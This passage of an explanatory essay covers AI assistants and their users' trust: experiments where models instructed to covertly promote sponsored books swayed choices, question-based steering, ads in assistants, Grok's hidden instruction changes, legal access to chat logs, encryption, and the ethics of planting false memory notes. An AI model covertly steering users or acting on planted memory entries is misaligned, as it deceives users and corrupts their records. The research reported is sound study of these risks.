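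Conlon and Schwardmann think participants learned something from the AI's arguments and discounted its flattery. This is reassuring about ordinary flattery, but people can discount only a bias they expect. The consultant may know that her assistant tends to praise her drafts, but she has no reason to expect its advice to favor one of the suppliers.

### A hidden sales goal

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested that kind of hidden preference. They asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The software treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of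 the time.

Participants said afterwards whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
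| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Showing sponsored books first made little difference to how many people chose one, but telling the assistant to persuade people nearly tripled that share compared with the search page. Labels and a warning did not significantly reduce that share. When the assistant was also told to hide what it was doing, it persuaded fewer people, but only about 15% reported any bias.

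The models rarely made false claims. They praised nearly every sponsored book, but praise did not predict what people chose. The strongest predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. Both are easy to miss because a reader can't see how else the assistant might have described a book. The consultant would be in the same position if her assistant wrote three warm paragraphs about one supplier and two dull sentences about the other. People also chose sponsored books more often when the descriptions were tailored to them, unlike in the political experiments, perhaps because choosing a book depends more on personal taste.

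It's debatable how much harm this did. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book whether or not the assistant had tried to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion produced real conviction. It may also mean that the test wasn't sensitive enough to show a difference, since most people in every group preferred the dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups the assistant had tried to persuade. A slightly worse choice of e-book does little harm, but similar persuasion could do much more if it led a hospital group to overpay a supplier for years.

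An assistant can steer a user through its choice of questions, without slanting any description. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks about the feature on which a sponsored product does best. The customer answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the product that best fits her answers, but she never mentions a feature she cares about more, because the assistant didn't ask about it. An audit that only compared the recommendation with her answers would find nothing wrong. In a test with simulated customers, a mild commercial instruction had no effect, so the models did not steer this way on their own, but an explicit instruction to steer through questions did have an effect.

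### Advertising in real assistants

Providers have a financial motive to try some of this. Models are expensive to run, and Salvi and colleagues note that usage has grown faster than revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a "last resort". In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest subscription.

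OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It said they would be labeled and kept separate from the answers, and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. If OpenAI keeps this promise, its ads are much closer to the neutral placement in the book experiment, which had little effect on what people chose, than to the persuasion. But users have to trust OpenAI to keep it. Most people in the experiment couldn't tell when an assistant was promoting something, so users would be unlikely to notice if a provider changed its policy. What users tell ChatGPT can also still affect which ads they see, because OpenAI said it would choose ads partly by the topic of the conversation and, with personalization on, by the user's past chats.

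Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to influence them elsewhere, by selecting posts and ads for them on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health or politics for ads, and it did not initially introduce the practice in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Users in other places could opt out only by not using the assistant. Jain and colleagues point out that the Meta AI app also uses data from Facebook and Instagram to tailor its answers.

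An ad for boots is not covert steering in itself, because everyone can see that it is an ad. But a user might not notice the connection between an ad and what she told the assistant. If the consultant told such an assistant that she was worried about losing her biggest client and then saw ads for business loans, she might take them for a coincidence.

### When a provider changes the instructions

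The clearest real cases of someone using hidden instructions to change an assistant's political answers involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users found a standing instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

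In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. In July, after another change, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and blamed instructions that made Grok echo the tone of the posts it was answering. The July change was probably a mistake, while the February instruction had an obvious beneficiary.

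Nobody measured whether these changes altered what Grok's users believed. But the changes show that a few sentences written by one person inside a company can change an assistant's answers for everyone who uses it. People noticed the May and July changes within hours because the results were so bizarre. The February change was much closer to covert steering, since an answer with some sources missing looks like any other answer. Users discovered it by getting Grok to reveal its instructions.

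After the May incident, xAI started publishing Grok's standing instructions. Outsiders can compare versions, which would expose another change like February's if the published text is complete and in use. Publication would not reveal a slant that came from the model's training, or the private instructions of an operator that built its own product on the model.

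## Who can read what a person has told an assistant?

Someone who wants to know what the consultant thinks of the two suppliers can read her assistant's records, without planting a note in the assistant or slanting its answers. Her provider's staff can read some of what she has written. An employer, the other side in a lawsuit, the police, a company that buys the provider's assets, or a thief can also do so in some circumstances. American law protects what she tells an assistant less than what she tells a lawyer or a therapist, and how much less depends partly on which court hears the case.

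### The provider's staff

A language model can work only on readable text, so the provider of an ordinary assistant holds its users' words in a form that staff could read. In the United States, the provider's own privacy policy largely determines what staff may do with those words. Some staff read conversations to improve the model, as Google's reviewers do with some Gemini chats.

OpenAI also reviews some conversations for safety. Its software flags those that may involve dangerous behavior, and staff can then read them. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company may contact the police. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a case in Palm Beach County, Florida. OpenAI contacted the FBI about Darren Zhou, a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend. Local police identified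 her and found that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Canada but did not tell police about it. She opened a second account, and eight months after the ban she killed eight people, six of them children, in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told police about the first account, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

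In both cases OpenAI had good reason to look. But it has not said how often it reports users to the police, so outsiders can't compare the threats its staff catch with the harmless conversations they read while looking for them.

### Employers

An organization that pays for an account usually controls the records. Administrators of Claude's workplace plans, for example, can export employees' memory files. American employers can generally read what staff write on company systems, especially if they have warned staff in a written policy.

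The leading cases involve tools older than AI assistants. In City of Ontario v. Quon (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled that a California city acted lawfully when it read messages a police officer had sent on a work pager, because the city had a work-related reason and searched no more than it needed to. European employers have less freedom. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), an employer fired a man after reading personal messages he had sent from a work chat account. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the employer warned him in advance how far the monitoring would go.

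The consultant works for herself, but she could still have this problem. If her client, the hospital group, gave her an account on its own plan for the length of the project, it could export any doubts about the group that she recorded there.

### The other side in a lawsuit

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Judges can limit demands that are too broad or burdensome, but material isn't exempt just because it's private, and courts can order people to hand over their diaries. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* explains that ordinary chats with an assistant are treated the same way, and that lawyers can seek them from the user, the provider or both. If the supplier that lost the hospital contract sued, its lawyers could ask for every diary entry in which the consultant discussed the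 bids.

A teenager known in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that they had contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one conversation, he had asked what his father meant by saying that he would get a million-dollar settlement and that if this didn't make him happy, nothing would. His lawyers settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. A partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan said the messages had not affected the outcome, but that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a therapist, without realizing that the other side's expert could quote them.

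TechSpot reports that in August 2026 The Washington Post counted 12 public court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot conversations. The true number is probably higher, because much of the evidence lawyers and police collect never becomes public. Even so, it is small compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT every week. The consultant's risk comes from advising on contracts that losing bidders have a reason to challenge.

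### The New York Times case

Courts can also reach the conversations of people who have nothing to do with a lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced for its users. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including chats it would otherwise have deleted at users' request. *From Prompt to Production*, in Colorado Lawyer, notes that the order applied regardless of users' privacy preferences. OpenAI therefore kept the chats that users deleted that summer, even though they had disappeared from the users' screens. Its duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025.

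The court then ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026. Most of the conversations came from people unconnected to the case. Removing names protects the consultant less than it protects someone who asked for a soup recipe, because the consultant's notes describe a particular hospital group choosing between two suppliers.

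Another judge later summarized the January order as finding that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to an AI platform that keeps them in the normal course of business. That judge then applied the same reasoning to a criminal defendant.

### Heppner's notes

In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, so that one side can't simply take the other's preparation.

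Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. Before he was indicted on charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, he used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defense. He later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents with a search warrant seized about 31 of these documents from his home. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them.

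Rakoff gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not apply:

- Claude is not a lawyer. Some commentators had compared using an assistant to using a word processor, but Rakoff replied that typing something in a word processor doesn't make it privileged either.
- The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time said that it collected what users typed and what Claude answered, used both for training, and could disclose personal data to third parties in connection with disputes, even without a subpoena.
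- Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice. Rakoff called this perhaps a closer call, because Heppner meant to talk to his lawyers about the results. But his lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer.

Heppner did not make the documents privileged by sending them to his lawyers afterwards. The work-product doctrine did not protect them either, because he had written them on his own initiative and they did not reveal his lawyers' strategy at the time.

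A footnote in the opinion may affect more people than the main ruling. Heppner's lawyers said he had typed things they told him into Claude. Rakoff wrote that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. By that reasoning, someone who pastes her lawyer's email into an assistant to have it explained could lose the email's privilege.

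### Courts that ruled the other way

On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling in court, a federal court in Michigan reached a different result in an employment case, Warner v. Gilbarco. The plaintiff had prepared her case with ChatGPT, and the court let her withhold the material from her former employer. According to Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026), the court reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons". People give up work-product protection by showing material to their opponent or sharing it in a way likely to reach their opponent, and using ChatGPT does neither.

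In March, a federal court in Colorado took a similar view in another employment case, Morgan v. V2X. It protected the plaintiff's AI-assisted preparation but made him name the tool he used, because V2X had a right to know where its confidential documents were going. Berman (2026), in *Important A.I. Work Product and Protective Order Decision*, highlights the court's statement that people do not lose a reasonable expectation of privacy just because their words pass through another company's systems. The judge compared AI tools with Gmail, according to Everlaw's *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery*.

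In June a Texas business court sided with these two rulings and rejected Rakoff's reasoning. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that the court's protection was limited. The plaintiff had to disclose all the discovery material it had given ChatGPT, as well as some pages that were not preparation for the lawsuit.

The courts' real conflict is over confidentiality. In Rakoff's view, a user who accepts a policy like Anthropic's can't reasonably expect her words to stay private, while the Colorado court thought that a company's access to her words doesn't settle the matter. Foley & Lardner presents the rulings as a split over whether sharing work product with an AI tool gives up its protection, but the courts disagree less on that point than it appears. Rakoff denied work-product protection because no lawyer had directed Heppner's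 notes, not because Heppner had shown them to Claude. The plaintiffs in Michigan and Colorado were representing themselves, so they had no lawyer to direct them.

This stems from the older disagreement over whether an assistant is more like a notebook or a colleague. The Michigan court treated ChatGPT as a tool. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's result by arguing that a user who consults such a system is talking to something.

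These rulings would give the consultant little protection. She writes her diary to decide what to recommend, not to prepare for a lawsuit, so even the most protective of these courts would probably let the losing supplier's lawyers read it.

### What the police need

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. To search someone's home or phone, police usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. But under the third-party doctrine, the amendment generally doesn't protect information that people voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in 1976 to bank records and in 1979 to the phone numbers a person dials. It reasoned that a customer who tells her bank something takes the risk that the bank will pass it on. Police could therefore get such records without a warrant.

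Applied strictly, the doctrine would cover everything the consultant types, because she sends it all to her provider. But courts have made exceptions. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that police need a warrant for the contents of emails stored by a provider, and in 2018 the Supreme Court required one for long-term records of a phone's location, which reveal a lot about someone's life. A diary kept with an assistant reveals at least as much as either. But neither case involved a chatbot, and the phrase "voluntarily disclosed" in the January order against OpenAI shows how easily a judge can extend the older reasoning to one. Some philosophers argue that the government should not be able to obtain records so close to a person's thinking, even with a warrant.

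Congress added a second layer of protection in 1986 with the Stored Communications Act. It forbids certain companies from disclosing the contents of their users' communications, with exceptions such as emergencies and valid law enforcement demands. In practice, police generally need a warrant to get contents from a company the Act covers. The Act has no exception for an ordinary civil subpoena, so the other side in a lawsuit has to get the messages from the user.

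Whether the Act covers AI assistants is unclear, because Congress wrote it for email and for companies that store or process other people's data. ChatGPT doesn't carry messages between people. It does store and process data, but the Act protects that data only if the provider isn't allowed to look at it for purposes other than storage or processing. A provider that trains its models on users' chats may not meet that condition.

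Police often don't need the provider's help, because they can find conversations on a suspect's phone or, as with Heppner, on devices in his home. When they do ask, OpenAI sometimes supplies data. In the second half of 2025 it disclosed information from more than 80 accounts, a tiny share of its users but over four times as many as in the same period of 2024.

### The Tumbler Ridge logs

The Stored Communications Act came up again in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. The shooter's conversations with ChatGPT are part of the court record, and OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep them secret.

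American court records are public by default, and on December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to make an exception because OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons for one. The press had already reported many of the conversations. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law and the Canadian police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. OpenAI also cited the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. She did not rule that the Act does not apply, so another provider could still make the argument with more success.

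Corley ordered the release of the logs on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The plaintiffs had asked her to withhold these, and she gave the two sides 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for keeping them sealed. She refused a request to remove possible sexual content, writing that a central issue in the case is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

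The user who had these conversations is dead, and Corley noted that no individual or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in them. Only OpenAI argued for privacy, but a provider can have its own reasons for protecting a user's secrets, and these logs may show that OpenAI's product behaved badly.

### Whoever buys a failed provider

A company can also sell its users' conversations. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with a plan to sell its assets. The attorneys general of the US states say its data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Many users treated the characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners.

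American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customers' personal data when the company's privacy policy promised not to transfer it. Before approving such a sale, the court must either find that it is consistent with the policy, or appoint an independent privacy ombudsman and weigh the sale's effects. Character.AI says its policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases asked for an ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. At the end of October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

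In November a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million for the app and its user data, or less than 50 cents an account. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge let the bid open an auction, planned for December 1, on condition that the company reveal the backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors. By then, 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge".

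That goes a little too far, because a court can attach conditions to a sale. But a user who trusted Character.AI in 2024 had no way to judge who might own her conversations in 2027. If the company wins its argument, it needed only a clause in a policy that few users read, and it is doubtful that accepting such a clause counts as consent. The consultant has been writing in her diary for years and plans to continue, so her provider could also change hands in that time, though it may look much safer now.

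### Thieves

Breaking into someone's account is a crime almost everywhere, but the law helps the victim only if somebody catches the thief. The easiest way in is often to steal the user's login. In 2023 the security company Group-IB found saved ChatGPT logins from more than 100,000 infected devices in records that criminals trade. Anyone who bought a working login could read the account's saved conversations. The planted memory that sent Johann Rehberger a user's messages worked without a password.

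Providers can also expose chats by mistake. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese provider DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it. An accident like this can't expose chats the provider has already deleted, so keeping chats longer, whether for the user's convenience or because a court requires it, puts more of them at risk.

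### What European law changes

Under the third-party doctrine in American constitutional law, a person can lose protection for information by giving it to a company. The European Union's GDPR instead places duties on the company, which needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data and may generally use the data only for the purposes it collected them for. Users can ask for a copy of their data and, in many circumstances, for deletion. Anyone who buys the company has to follow the same rules.

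These rights protect a European user better against her provider, or anyone who buys the company, than against a court. In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins points out that the GDPR creates no special right to keep AI conversations out of evidence, and European police can still obtain data under their countries' own laws. A consultant in Paris would have a good case against the sale of her diary to an investment firm, but a much weaker one against a demand for it from a French judge investigating bribery in hospital contracts.

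### Should conversations with an AI be privileged?

Altman has called for an "AI privilege", arguing that people confide in assistants much as they do in doctors, lawyers and therapists. A privilege is stronger than ordinary confidentiality because it keeps relevant evidence out of court even when a judge would otherwise demand it.

Arizona's legislature has considered *House Bill 2410* (2026), which would make a conversation with an AI privileged if the same conversation with a human professional would have been. Its sponsor, the lawyer Alexander Kolodin, argues that people who seek legal or medical advice need to know that an opponent can't use their questions against them later, according to A.I. Agenda's *The AI Committee Keeps Its Cool*. The argument is strongest for people who can't afford a professional, because asking ChatGPT about a legal case creates evidence, while a wealthy defendant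 can discuss the same things with a lawyer in private.

Robbins opposes any legal privilege for what people tell AI assistants. He argues that existing privileges protect a relationship with a person who has an enforceable duty to keep secrets and can lose a license for breaking it. A provider has no comparable duty and can change its terms. He finds no evidence that people need a privilege to confide in an assistant, since they already do so without one. People could also abuse the privilege by passing incriminating material through an AI system to make it secret. Rakoff relied on Robbins's essay when he wrote that recognized privileges require a trusting human relationship.

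The families in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits want to prove what ChatGPT told the shooter, and a broad privilege could hide the logs, which are the best evidence of it. A privilege could have exceptions for crime and imminent danger, as existing ones do, but many harmful conversations involve no crime. If an assistant encouraged someone's delusions, a privilege that the provider could invoke might protect the provider more than the user. Letting only the user invoke or waive the privilege would solve part of this problem, but not if the user has died or wants to hide what she did to someone else.

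It is also somewhat odd to keep conversations from judges while the provider can still use them for training or advertising. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that a credible privilege might have to forbid providers from reading protected conversations, or require systems that prevent it.

Robbins would prefer laws that limit what providers can do: short storage periods, training on sensitive conversations only when the user agrees, independent audits, and disclosure in emergencies and serious cases under a judge's supervision. Judges could still protect a litigant by reading the material privately first or by removing parts of it. These limits seem to suit most of the readers described here better than a privilege would, because a privilege works only in legal proceedings and doesn't stop curious staff, buyers or thieves. They would also help the consultant more than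 Arizona's bill would, because advice from a management consultant isn't privileged, so her conversations about the bids wouldn't be either. The weakness of Robbins's plan is that R.K.C.'s opponents could probably still have obtained his chats.

### What encryption can and can't do

If a provider has never been able to read what a person tells an assistant, it can't hand over, sell or lose that information. Three methods aim to prevent the provider from reading it, and each makes some of the assistant's features harder to offer.

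The simplest safeguard is on-device processing, in which the model runs on the user's phone or computer. Her words don't reach a provider unless the assistant uses an outside service such as web search. The quality is lower, since the largest models don't fit on a phone. The assistant's memory of her also stays on that device unless she copies it to another one.

End-to-end encryption works well for messages between people. The sender's phone scrambles the text, and only the recipient's phone has the key, so the company carrying the message can't read it. With an assistant, the recipient is a model that usually runs on the provider's machines, so the provider is at one of the two ends. Encryption can still protect the saved history if only the user's devices hold the key. But each time the model needs an old note, the user's device has to unlock it and send it in readable form. A background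 process like ChatGPT's dreaming could not revise the user's memories overnight, because the provider's software would have only scrambled text. A user who lost the key would also lose the history.

Confidential computing tries to protect text while the model is working on it. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine and from the provider's administrators. Before sending anything, the user's device can check a signed report of which software is running there. If that software keeps no copies, the provider has nothing readable to disclose.

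The protection ends when the data leaves that environment. The International Center for Law & Economics lists persistent memory, outside tools, human safety review and account history as reasons it might leave. Memory can still work if the provider stores it encrypted and only the isolated software can decrypt it, but that takes more engineering and adds another key to protect. The user also has to trust the chip's design, which researchers have sometimes defeated with physical access to the machine. A provider that adopted these safeguards voluntarily could weaken them later, for business reasons or under government pressure.

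| | Model on the user's device | Saved history encrypted with her key | Confidential computing, no copies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff | Can't read anything | Can't read saved chats, but could read text while the model works on it | Can't read anything if the isolation holds |
| Court order or warrant served on the provider | Nothing to hand over | Scrambled text, plus anything it kept from processing | Nothing readable to hand over |
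| Buyer of a failed provider | Gets no chats | Gets scrambled text | Gets no chats |
| Court order served on the user, or a search of her phone | Exposes the chats | Exposes the chats | Exposes any copy she kept |
| Memory between conversations | Works, on that device | Works only when her device unlocks the notes | Needs a separate encrypted store |

None of these methods stops an assistant from storing a false note. The consultant's assistant would still read the sales agent's brochure and store the claim about the cheaper supplier, and the encryption would protect that claim along with everything else.

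They would also prevent the kind of review that led police to Zhou. Software inside the isolated environment could still refuse to help someone plan an attack, and it could send the provider's staff any conversation it classified as dangerous. But the provider could then read those conversations, and the consultant would have to trust the provider not to make the software flag more kinds of conversation.

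## Is interfering with someone's assistant the same as interfering with their mind?

If a sales agent plants a false note in the consultant's assistant, a lawyer would probably look for an offence involving fraud, computers or data. Clark and Chalmers suggested in 1998 that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If the assistant's records are part of the consultant's mind, tampering with them is closer to assault than to fraud.

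### The argument for extended assault

Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), developed this suggestion into an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is personal assault to intentionally harm a part of someone that is responsible for her mental or other faculties.
2. Devices outside the body can make up part of her mental faculties if they are properly integrated into her thinking.
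3. So intentionally compromising such a device plausibly counts as personal assault.

They didn't try to prove the second premise, a version of the extended mind thesis, and described the conclusion as an early idea that deserves serious consideration.

In Carter and Palermos's main example, a hacker hides malware in an app, and it disables the laptops of two people who install it. The first laptop is new. The owner of the second has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and notifications to suit the way he works. Carter and Palermos argue that the hacker damaged the first person's property but assaulted the second. By the same reasoning, an attack on the consultant's assistant, which holds years of her notes, would be worse than an attack on an account she opened yesterday.

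Neil Harbisson, an artist who sees no colors, wears a device on his head that turns them into sounds. In 2012 police at a demonstration tried to pull it off. Suppose they had damaged it so that he heard the wrong sound for each color, without hurting his body. Carter and Palermos think it would be mere prejudice in favor of biology to call this property damage, since scrambling the colors a sighted person sees would plainly be assault. The intuition is strong, but that may be partly because the device is on his head. Pulling at something on a man's head is probably assault, whatever the thing does. The consultant's records, by contrast, are on a provider's computers, so someone could change them without touching her.

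### What the English case decided

For the first premise, Carter and Palermos rely on *Regina v Mike Chan Fook* (1993), an English Court of Appeal judgment. Chan Fook suspected a student, Sidney Martins, of stealing a ring. He interrogated Martins, dragged him upstairs and locked him in a room. Martins tried to escape through the window, but fell and was injured. The prosecution argued that Martins's fear before the fall was enough to count as "actual bodily harm", even if Chan Fook had not physically injured him.

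The judges wrote that bodily injury can include injury to "parts of his body responsible for his mental and other faculties". Carter and Palermos read this as leaving room for the view that a part's function matters rather than its material. On that view, a device that did the same job might count as such a part.

The judgment gives that reading little support. The court held that bodily harm can include harm to the brain and nervous system, not only to skin, flesh and bones. It did not consider anything outside the body. It also held that fear, distress and panic are not bodily harm, nor is any other state of mind unless it is evidence of an identifiable clinical condition. The prosecution had no expert evidence of such a condition, so the court quashed Chan Fook's conviction.

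For the consultant, the requirement of a clinical condition is a bigger obstacle than the reference to the body. If the sales agent could put the false memory about the cheaper supplier straight into her brain, the belief itself would not be bodily harm under this ruling, because believing something false about a supplier isn't a psychiatric illness. The same false belief in her assistant would not be bodily harm either, even if the assistant counts as part of her mind.

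The first premise is more convincing as a moral claim. Carter and Palermos cite the philosopher Gerald Cohen's account of self-ownership, which says people have rights over their powers as well as themselves. On this account, taking away someone's ability to remember would wrong her even if she felt no pain. They also point out that an unconscious person can still be assaulted.

But the premise fits some attacks better than others. Someone who wiped the consultant's whole memory store would take away an ability, as the hacker did when he disabled the customized laptop. The agent's brochure adds one false entry to her assistant's memory but leaves the assistant working as well as before. Someone who lies to Inga about the museum's address also gives her a false belief, and nobody would call that assault. A defender of the argument needs to explain why a planted note is worse than a lie.

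### Does an assistant meet the second premise?

Carter and Palermos use Palermos's feedback test, which requires person and device to influence each other continuously. A shopping list and phone numbers stored on a SIM card fail this test, but a laptop or smartphone can pass. They allow that Otto's notebook might pass too, if he always had it open and kept going back and forth between its pages.

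By this test, an hour the consultant spends arguing with her assistant over a pricing model is the strongest candidate for being part of her mind. Diary entries that she dictates in March and rereads in June are more like the shopping list, though they did better under the trust-and-glue conditions. The choice of test matters a great deal because an attacker who plants a note changes stored entries and may never disturb a live conversation.

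A memory that updates itself is a better candidate for being part of the mind than a diary is. Palermos (2025), in *Cyborg Rights*, argues that technology joins the mind when it takes part in the constant process by which memories, beliefs and desires revise one another. He thinks smartphones already show signs of this, for example when an app brings up old photos that suit the moment. ChatGPT's dreaming goes further, because it revises stored memories in light of new conversations. But the provider's software makes those revisions, perhaps every night, and the user may not see them. If it is wrong to rewrite someone's extended memory without asking, these revisions may be wrong too.

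Another objection is that a broken laptop is easier to replace than an injured brain. Carter and Palermos reply that, by this reasoning, cutting off someone's natural arm would become mere property damage once bionic arms worked just as well. They concede that, for now, destroying a device may not be assault if its owner can restore everything from a backup. They then shift their concern to online accounts and the backups themselves, where an assistant's memory is usually stored. A backup would help the consultant if someone wiped her records, but it would help less if someone planted a note, because she would need to know that the note existed and when it was planted.

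### Planting a belief and erasing one

Palermos gives a reason to treat a planted note as worse than a lie. Until now, people who wanted to change someone's mind have had to go through her senses, usually by telling or showing her something, so she has had a chance to resist. Someone who rewrites the digital part of her mind doesn't give her that chance.

This is only partly true of the consultant. She doesn't notice the false note entering her assistant's memory, but she later reads the assistant's answer in ordinary words and could doubt it. However, she mistakes the claim for a record of her own work. If the sales agent had told her that the client had ruled out the cheaper supplier, she would have asked how he knew. Planting the note deceives her about the source of the claim as well as the supplier, which makes it worse than most lies, even if it isn't assault.

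As Clowes and colleagues describe, Carter later distinguished acquisition manipulation, in which someone causes a person to gain a belief, from eradication manipulation, in which someone causes her to lose one. Neither is wrong in itself, since a good teacher does both. They become wrong when they bypass the person's own judgment, as they would if someone altered Otto's notebook while he slept.

The brochure is a case of planting. Deleting the consultant's notes of the March meeting would be erasing. Erasing may be harder to discover, because a false entry can contradict other entries or lead back to a suspicious document, while a missing entry gives her nothing to question. Erasing the true record can also protect a planted false one, because checking new entries for consistency can expose a false note only if the true record is still there.

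Carter's distinction doesn't cover a slanted summary, which neither adds nor removes a stored belief, or someone secretly reading her diary, which changes nothing.

A planted belief can also become harder to disown over time. If the consultant believes the false note for a year and develops her own reasons for thinking the cheaper supplier was unsuitable, her belief comes to rest partly on her own reasoning. The agent still wronged her by planting the note, but if the provider found it and quietly removed everything connected with it, it would also remove some of her own thinking.

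### Mental data

Palermos makes a similar argument about reading people's records. In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), he starts from the fact that no one has ever been able to read the detailed contents of another person's brain. He argues that if a device is so integrated with someone's thinking that it is part of her mind, the information in it deserves the same protection as the information in her brain. He calls this information mental data.

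The consultant's skull gives her more privacy than a law against reading her diary would, because people can break laws and governments can change them. Palermos therefore considers two stronger protections. One is a law under which nobody could ever lawfully obtain mental data. The other is to require companies to design their products so that nobody else can obtain it, "no matter what some law may demand".

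For an AI assistant, the second protection would mean running the model on the user's device or in a sealed environment that the provider can't inspect. This could have kept Heppner's notes from prosecutors, but also the Tumbler Ridge conversations from the families suing OpenAI. Palermos acknowledges this kind of drawback, giving the example of a terrorist attack that the police might prevent by reading someone's data. In *Cyborg Rights* he leaves open whether privacy should be absolute.

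*Equivocation and Impracticality* (2023), a reply to Palermos in AJOB Neuroscience, defends the use of warrants, arguing that most people would want mental data to be protected like other data, until the police present a warrant. Possessing some data, such as images of child abuse, is itself a crime. The reply suggests that if governments could read minds, many people would even accept lawful searches of a mind for evidence of such crimes.

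This is a good objection to absolute protection, because treating a device like a brain does not settle how much protection a brain should have. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* finds that European human rights law does not forbid all non-consensual brain-reading in criminal justice. Brains have had near-absolute privacy mainly because nobody could read them. To show that an assistant's records should be equally unreadable, Palermos must also argue that this privacy was worth having even if it left some crimes unsolved. He does think people could not easily do without this privacy, but that claim rests on what people need rather than on where the mind ends.

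The reply's title also accuses Palermos of equivocation, which means using a term in two senses as though they were one. "Mental data" does invite this mistake, because it can mean data that plays the right role in someone's thinking but can also suggest data as private as an unspoken thought. The consultant's note that the finance director dislikes long contracts might be mental data in the first sense but not in the second, because the director told her this in a meeting.

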